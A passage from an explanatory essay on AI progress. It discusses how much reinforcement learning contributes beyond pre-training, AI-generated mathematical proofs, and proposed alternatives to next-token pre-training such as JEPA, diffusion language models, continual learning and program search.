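where a, b and c are fitted constants. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, so of two models with equal loss, one released a year later would score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. Improvement at equal loss was therefore about 52% as fast as improvement overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

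The 52% combines the effect of RL with that of everything else, apart from loss, that improved over time, including distillation and longer reasoning. All 19 models could already reason at length, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models. In the open models, better base models seem to account for roughly half of the progress.

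METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain how a model improves so much without predicting text better. Of two models with the same loss, one might check its work and abandon a bad approach while the other writes at length without making progress. The first would also benefit more from written steps, which let a network do more computation than a single pass allows.

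Capability scores don't show whether the ability was new, because they allow only a limited number of attempts. GPT-4o's base model might also have solved the problems o3 solved if given a thousand tries.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord has argued that RL is an extremely inefficient way to learn. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model can receive from each kind of training:

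- In pre-training, each token is a separate lesson. Naming one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of that, which leaves about 3 bits per token for most of training.
- In RL on problems with checkable answers, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. That is at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

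By these figures, RL supplies about 30,000 times less information for each token. For a task that takes a million tokens, the gap is about a hundred times larger still. Even one bit per attempt is the maximum, which a model receives only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 1% or 99%, this is only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

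Ord acknowledges several reasons why this comparison may matter less than it seems. The figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. Partial credit can provide more than one bit. And one bit about whether a model's proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment.

The argument also has different consequences for bringing out existing abilities and for creating new ones. Choosing one of 1,000 methods that a base model already has takes only about ten bits of information. If RL mostly makes choices like this, very little information could greatly improve the results. Building a method from nothing could take much more.

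Results since 2024 show that RL's inefficiency has not prevented rapid progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and RL. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the speedup came at different times at different companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, which would make sense if each company sped up when it began large-scale RL for reasoning.

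The timing does not fit perfectly, though. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, and *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, finds a similar change in METR's data in February or March. OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend, so something else must have contributed at the start.

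RL also has steeply diminishing returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using a hundred times as much RL compute raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while using a hundred times as much compute to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate in the RL chart, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. Such increases were affordable when RL was a small part of the training budget, but they become very expensive once RL spending rivals pre-training. RL may therefore remove some limits of pre-training but have its own limit on the rate of improvement.

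Ord's best guess is that RL produces deep skills in whatever developers choose to train and improves other skills less. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, improves thousands of skills that nobody specifically set out to train.

Some recent results fit this prediction. METR found in November 2026 that models were still improving quickly at coding but were weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may have little to do with bits, because RL needs a score and philosophical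 arguments are hard to score automatically. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence against Ord's prediction, unless OpenAI trained it on similar games.

### Proofs of open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a strong test of whether a model can go beyond its training text. The model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, and if the proof is written formally, a checker such as Lean can verify every step and reject plausible mistakes.

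OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in 2026, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

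The same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It says that telling puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can is NP-hard. Many other results in computer science depend on it. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

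The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved in November, again with the help of AI. We can't tell from AI's involvement alone how much of the proof came from people, so by itself the proof is weaker evidence of a model's independent ability than problems solved from a single prompt. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to a headline on Techkoll.

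These results refute the claim that such systems can only recombine their training text, at least if "recombine" means putting together existing arguments. In a looser sense, every proof, including those by human mathematicians, recombines known symbols and rules of logic. The results also show that a finished system can avoid the problem of the perfect predictor from before 1993, whose most likely "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem would have contained a mistake. RL can reward correct proofs over likely ones, and a proof checker can reject incorrect ones.

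But these are achievements of whole systems, which combine pre-training with RL and long reasoning. A single prompt limits how much people helped, but the system may still have tried many approaches before it answered. A base model that found the key idea once in 100,000 attempts could contribute to a successful system, even though anyone testing it by hand would conclude that it couldn't do the mathematics.

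Some evidence suggests that better pre-training mattered. OpenAI's major mathematical results began with a model whose loss was well below o3's. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model that solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, was GPT-6.2 Astra or shared its pre-training. RL on a weaker base model had not produced results of this kind. But OpenAI's RL methods had also improved since o3, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

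A better test would apply the same RL to base models with different pre-training losses and give all of them the same open problems. The base models would also make thousands of attempts without RL, and a proof checker would identify any correct proofs. If the RL-trained models found many proofs and the base models found almost none, RL had created an ability that pre-training alone had not. If the base models found many of the same proofs, pre-training had already supplied most of the mathematical ability.

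## Proposals to change the objective, the architecture or the way models learn

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both start from a conventionally pre-trained base model. Some researchers want to change pre-training itself, or do without it. The standard warning to them is computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. He reasoned that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a simpler method that uses more of it soon wins. Researchers build in their own knowledge because they usually treat the available computing power as fixed, which seems to leave few other ways to improve. Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, identifies the winning methods as search and learning.

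Critics reply that somebody has to invent those methods first. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that image-recognition networks rely on convolution, a structure people designed so that a network could recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asked which problems the lesson holds for. Language models are an awkward case for the lesson because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from human writing. Sutton said in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

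The lesson suggests testing whether a new method's advantage lasts as models get larger, though it doesn't settle which proposal to back. The advantage should shrink with scale if the method helps only because it builds in something a larger model would learn anyway, and should last or grow if the method makes better use of computation.

### Better data and better models

Patel and Han compared what better data and better models had contributed to pre-training. They took published model recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44 times.

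The 2019 corpus had only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later corpora drew on scrapes of the whole web, with much better filtering. One filtering method trains a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models matters less. They argue that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, because big networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory. An experiment with 10¹⁹ operations is too small to measure that benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. The ratio could therefore be very different at the frontier, where a run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times as large as the experiment. The same caution applies to most new objectives and architectures, which researchers have tried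 only in small models.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Besides compounding errors, LeCun's main complaint about language models is that they learn from descriptions of the world instead of the world itself. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on directions for New York taxis, which could produce sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta in late 2025 and now works at AMI Labs on "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM.

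AMI Labs' launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), calls generative models "astonishingly successful" at language but says they don't work well on data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable. To predict the next frame of a video of a tree, for example, a model has to guess where every leaf will move.

LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing data. It has three parts, as *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) explains:

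1. A context encoder turns the visible part of the input into vectors.
2. A target encoder does the same for the hidden part.
3. A predictor estimates the target vectors from the context vectors, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real ones.

The encoders can omit the leaves from their vectors, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them. But they could also omit everything else by giving every input the same vector. The predictions would then be perfect, although the network would have learned nothing. To make this collapse less likely, developers usually don't train the target encoder directly. They may instead set its weights to a slow-moving average of the context encoder's weights.

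The largest JEPA predictor to date controls robots. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data that included 15,022 hours of robot video. An existing encoder turns camera images into vectors, and the predictor estimates how these will change after a given movement. To plan, the system receives a picture of the desired result, tests many sequences of movements in the predictor, and looks for the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. With a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at moving one to another place.

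These models also need scale. In simulation, none could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² operations. Their prediction error followed a scaling law, and the fit suggests that the largest models are already close to the irreducible error for their current data and training. Training the predictors on ten steps of their own output instead of two lowered this limit and made them better at planning around obstacles. The mismatch between teacher forcing and later use had therefore been harming both prediction and planning.

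RoboJEPA is mainly Meta's work, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as AMI's. LeCun co-authored LeWorldModel, a system with about 15 million parameters that plans 48 times as fast as some larger alternatives, according to French Tech Journal. Models with pre-trained encoders still do better in visually complex scenes. It is hard to judge how much further AMI has got because the company is secretive, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article.

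The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a more basic objection. According to 蒋, Mitchell says that "world model" has come to mean everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model must represent or whether it would lead to general intelligence.

### Why JEPA has trouble with text

Results on robot video don't show whether JEPA could replace next-token prediction for language. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that the standard JEPA can't, because text is too ambiguous. Suppose that "He went to the bank to" is equally likely to continue with "fish" or "borrow", and that the encoder represents these as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A next-token predictor can give each word a probability of 0.5. A JEPA has to predict a single vector, and the one with the lowest average squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which represents neither word.

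The error is then 0.5 whichever word comes next, and a better predictor can't reduce it. The encoder can reduce it by giving both words nearly the same vector, but that erases the difference the encoder was supposed to learn. This is less of a problem with photographs, because the surrounding pixels usually leave little doubt about what a hidden patch contains.

Dinh and Vo trained two similar systems, one on 100,000 images and the other on 100,000 sentences. The image system kept learning, while the text system soon stopped improving at prediction and later collapsed. They also trained a text JEPA and BERT, which predicts hidden words, on the same 3 million sentences. BERT scored 81.9% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, while the JEPA scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. The models were small, and Dinh and Vo don't rule out that a JEPA could work on text if it kept several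 possible continuations separate.

LeCun's own work on text avoids this problem by keeping the next-token loss. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, add a second term to it:

L = next-token loss + λ × distance between predicted and actual code vectors,

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The training data consists of pairs, such as a description of a search pattern and the code for it, and the model has to predict the code's vector from the description. When the team trained a model with about a billion parameters from scratch on such pairs, its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.6%. But the method takes about three times as much training compute. It also needs paired data, which the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) considers its main limitation.

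The same three researchers removed the need for pairs in *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026). They assume that a model's internal vector should move in nearly a straight line as it reads a text. For three positions s, r and t, in that order, the extra loss is

1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ),

where h is the vector at each position. The loss is 0 if the vector keeps going in the same direction, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. With this term, a model fine-tuned on a sixteenth of a dataset of search patterns was as accurate as one fine-tuned normally on all of it.

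Huang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that this violates the data term of Chinchilla-style scaling laws, because the Chinchilla formula describes loss in pre-training on general text, not accuracy after fine-tuning on one narrow dataset. The benefit may also fade with scale, since the best weight for the extra loss was 0.02 for a 1-billion-parameter model, 0.01 for 3 billion and 0.0025 for 8 billion. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but Sutton's lesson does imply that a built-in assumption will help less with scale.

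Other additions bring further gains on small tasks. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) beats LLM-JEPA on several datasets by storing and reusing training pairs. *DLLM-JEPA* combines JEPA with a diffusion language model and raises that model's score on school mathematics by 1.8 percentage points.

### Filling in text in any order

Diffusion language models could help with the shortage of text. They still learn to predict tokens, but they use the context on both sides instead of working from left to right. During training, the software hides a random proportion of each text's tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the network predicts them from the visible ones. To generate text, the network starts with every token hidden and reveals some at each step. Tokens it reveals at the same step may not fit together, as in "New York Lakers".

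Hiding different words each time a text is repeated makes the repetition more useful because the task changes. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, so ordinary training provides at most six different tasks, one for each word, while there are 63 ways to hide at least one word.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared diffusion models with ordinary autoregressive ones using up to 100 million unique tokens. With the largest corpus, a compute-optimal diffusion model had a loss of 10.65 after one pass, much worse than the ordinary model's 7.07. But the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best ordinary one reached 3.71 after 50 and then began to overfit. In Muennighoff's formula for repeated text, the constant R\* was about 500 for diffusion and 31 for ordinary models. This means that a hundred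 passes over a corpus are equivalent to one pass over about 91 times as much fresh text for a diffusion model, but only 31 times as much for an ordinary one.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found much the same in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion also overtook ordinary training sooner in larger models, so its advantage on scarce text did not shrink as models grew. A 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model also overtook its ordinary counterpart when trained with about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

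Diffusion overtakes ordinary training only above a certain amount of compute. In Prabhudesai's fit, this threshold grows in proportion to U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much text raises it about 150-fold. For 10 trillion tokens, it would be about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, more than 30,000 times as much as a run of 10²⁶ operations.

That is a huge extrapolation and may be too pessimistic. Ni's Python model used about 1.5 × 10²² operations, roughly a seventieth of what the formula gives for 10 billion tokens, though it overtook the autoregressive model on programming tests and not on loss. Even a seventieth of 3 × 10³⁰ operations is far beyond current training runs. Diffusion is therefore more promising for a rare language or a collection of medical records than for a company with trillions of unused tokens.

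Researchers also disagree about whether diffusion itself causes the gain. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to the random hiding of tokens. It reports that ordinary models can do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Ni and colleagues found that such noise helped ordinary models but left them behind diffusion models, and Prabhudesai's team found that it didn't help at all. But Prabhudesai's team used a standard amount of weight decay, far less than Kim's team needed for large models on limited text, so its comparison may have put ordinary models at a disadvantage.

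In another of Prabhudesai's experiments, an ordinary model trained on each text in 16 different orders performed nearly as well as the diffusion model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from variety in the training tasks, which developers can add without giving up autoregressive generation.

Much larger diffusion models exist. Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 (2025) has 100 billion parameters, but its developers converted it from a model they had already trained to predict the next token.

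### Learning after deployment

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Whatever it learns in a conversation stays only in its context and disappears afterwards unless somebody saves it. Continual learning would let the weights keep changing.

One approach is test-time training, in which a model keeps learning while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues have a model read a long document in chunks and, after each one, adjust some of its weights to lower its next-token loss on that chunk. An earlier training stage chooses starting weights from which these adjustments work well. With 3 billion parameters, the model gained as much from longer contexts, measured by loss, as an ordinary transformer did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than the transformer at finding one specific detail in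 a long text, because its weights hold only a compressed version of the text.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, treats a network as several learners that update at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, the context changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. The team's model, Hope, adds parts that update at rates between these two, so that some can adapt quickly while others keep information for longer. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

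Neither result shows that a model can learn usefully for months. When a network trains on new material, it tends to lose older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Changing weights also make safety testing harder, because the results of tests run before release may no longer apply a month later. A model with fixed weights can already get some of the benefits of continued learning by keeping notes and looking things up. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games very well when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

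### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI can't get far beyond human knowledge by learning from human data. They want agents that act in the world for years and learn from the results. The rewards would come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, and the user's feedback would help decide which measurements count. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

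The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But its 3-billion-parameter network had first been pre-trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence for adding learning from experience to pre-training, but it doesn't show that pre-training can be left out.

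DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, but a computer can play millions of games in a short time and determine each result from the rules. The effects of a health assistant's advice may take months to appear. Toby Ord calculates that a single success or failure provides at most one bit of information. A measurement such as heart rate can also mislead, because some drugs lower it without making a healthy person any healthier.

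### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

Ordinary text can provide far more frequent rewards. *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to the right next token, used a 14-billion-parameter model. *RLP*, from Nvidia, rewards each piece of reasoning according to how much it helps:

reward = ln p(next token, with reasoning) − ln p(next token, without it).

If the reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The method works on any text because no person or program has to check an answer.

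*RLP* applied this to a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. After another 250 million tokens with the new reward, the model averaged 61.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 42.8% for a version that had continued ordinary pre-training to 20 trillion tokens.

The gain is large for so little text, but the model has to write several pieces of reasoning for each token it predicts, so each token takes much more compute. Ordinary reinforcement learning may also produce some of the same gain later. In a smaller model, the advantage shrank but remained after both versions received the same post-training.

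### Searching for programs

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks deep learning alone handles new situations poorly. He proposes combining it with program search, in which the system takes a few examples of a task, tries many short programs, and keeps one that gives the right output for every example. If that program captures the rule, it can apply it exactly to much larger inputs, which a collection of heuristics can't do reliably.

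Searching for the right program is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. If a neural network narrows each step down to three likely operations, only 59,049 remain. In 2025 Chollet co-founded the company Ndea to develop this kind of guided search.

In the best-known results, language models guide the search for programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle and solved about half of a public set, far more than GPT-4o could solve alone. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to repeatedly improve programs, which another program scores. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969.

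Program search works only where something can check the candidate programs, which rules out most writing and much of medicine. It has also lost its clearest advantage over language models, because GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of the first ARC set. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that o3 was itself searching through programs, written in ordinary language as chains of thought. If he is right, reinforcement learning has taught language models a form of program search that nobody built into them.

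### Which proposals would replace pre-training

| Proposal | Limit it targets | Size of the largest models described | What happens to next-token pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA for robots | Text leaves out much of the physical world | 8 billion parameters | Video prediction replaces it |
| JEPA alone for text | Prediction of exact wording | About 0.3 billion | JEPA replaces it, but collapsed |
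| JEPA as an extra loss | Prediction of exact wording | 8 billion, in fine-tuning | Stays |
| Diffusion | Shortage of text | 8 billion from scratch, 100 billion by conversion | Prediction in any order replaces it |
| Continual learning | Fixed weights | 3 billion | Stays, and continues during use |
| Learning from experience | Limits of human knowledge | 3 billion (AlphaProof) | Stays as a starting point |
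| RL during pre-training | Prediction without reasoning | 14 billion | Stays, with a new stage added |
| Program search | Inexact rules | Large commercial models | Stays, and supplies the guide |

The proposals that have worked on language all still train on large amounts of human text, and most also keep the next-token loss. This fits the view in the blog post *Is Pre-training Hitting a Wall?* that there is no "magic architecture" and that progress will probably come from changing data, objectives and architecture together. Diffusion is the most developed replacement for the next-token objective. RoboJEPA is the most developed system that doesn't learn from text prediction, but it is built to move objects and can't answer questions.

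The replacements are also hard to judge because they have been trained with far less compute than frontier models. RoboJEPA's largest run used 9.5 × 10²² operations, about a thousandth of 10²⁶, and Ni's Python model used less. These runs are too small to show how a replacement would compare with next-token prediction at the frontier, and finding out would require training a very large model from scratch. An addition takes much less compute to test because it can start from an existing model. *RLP* used 250 million extra tokens, about one for every 79,000 the model had already seen.
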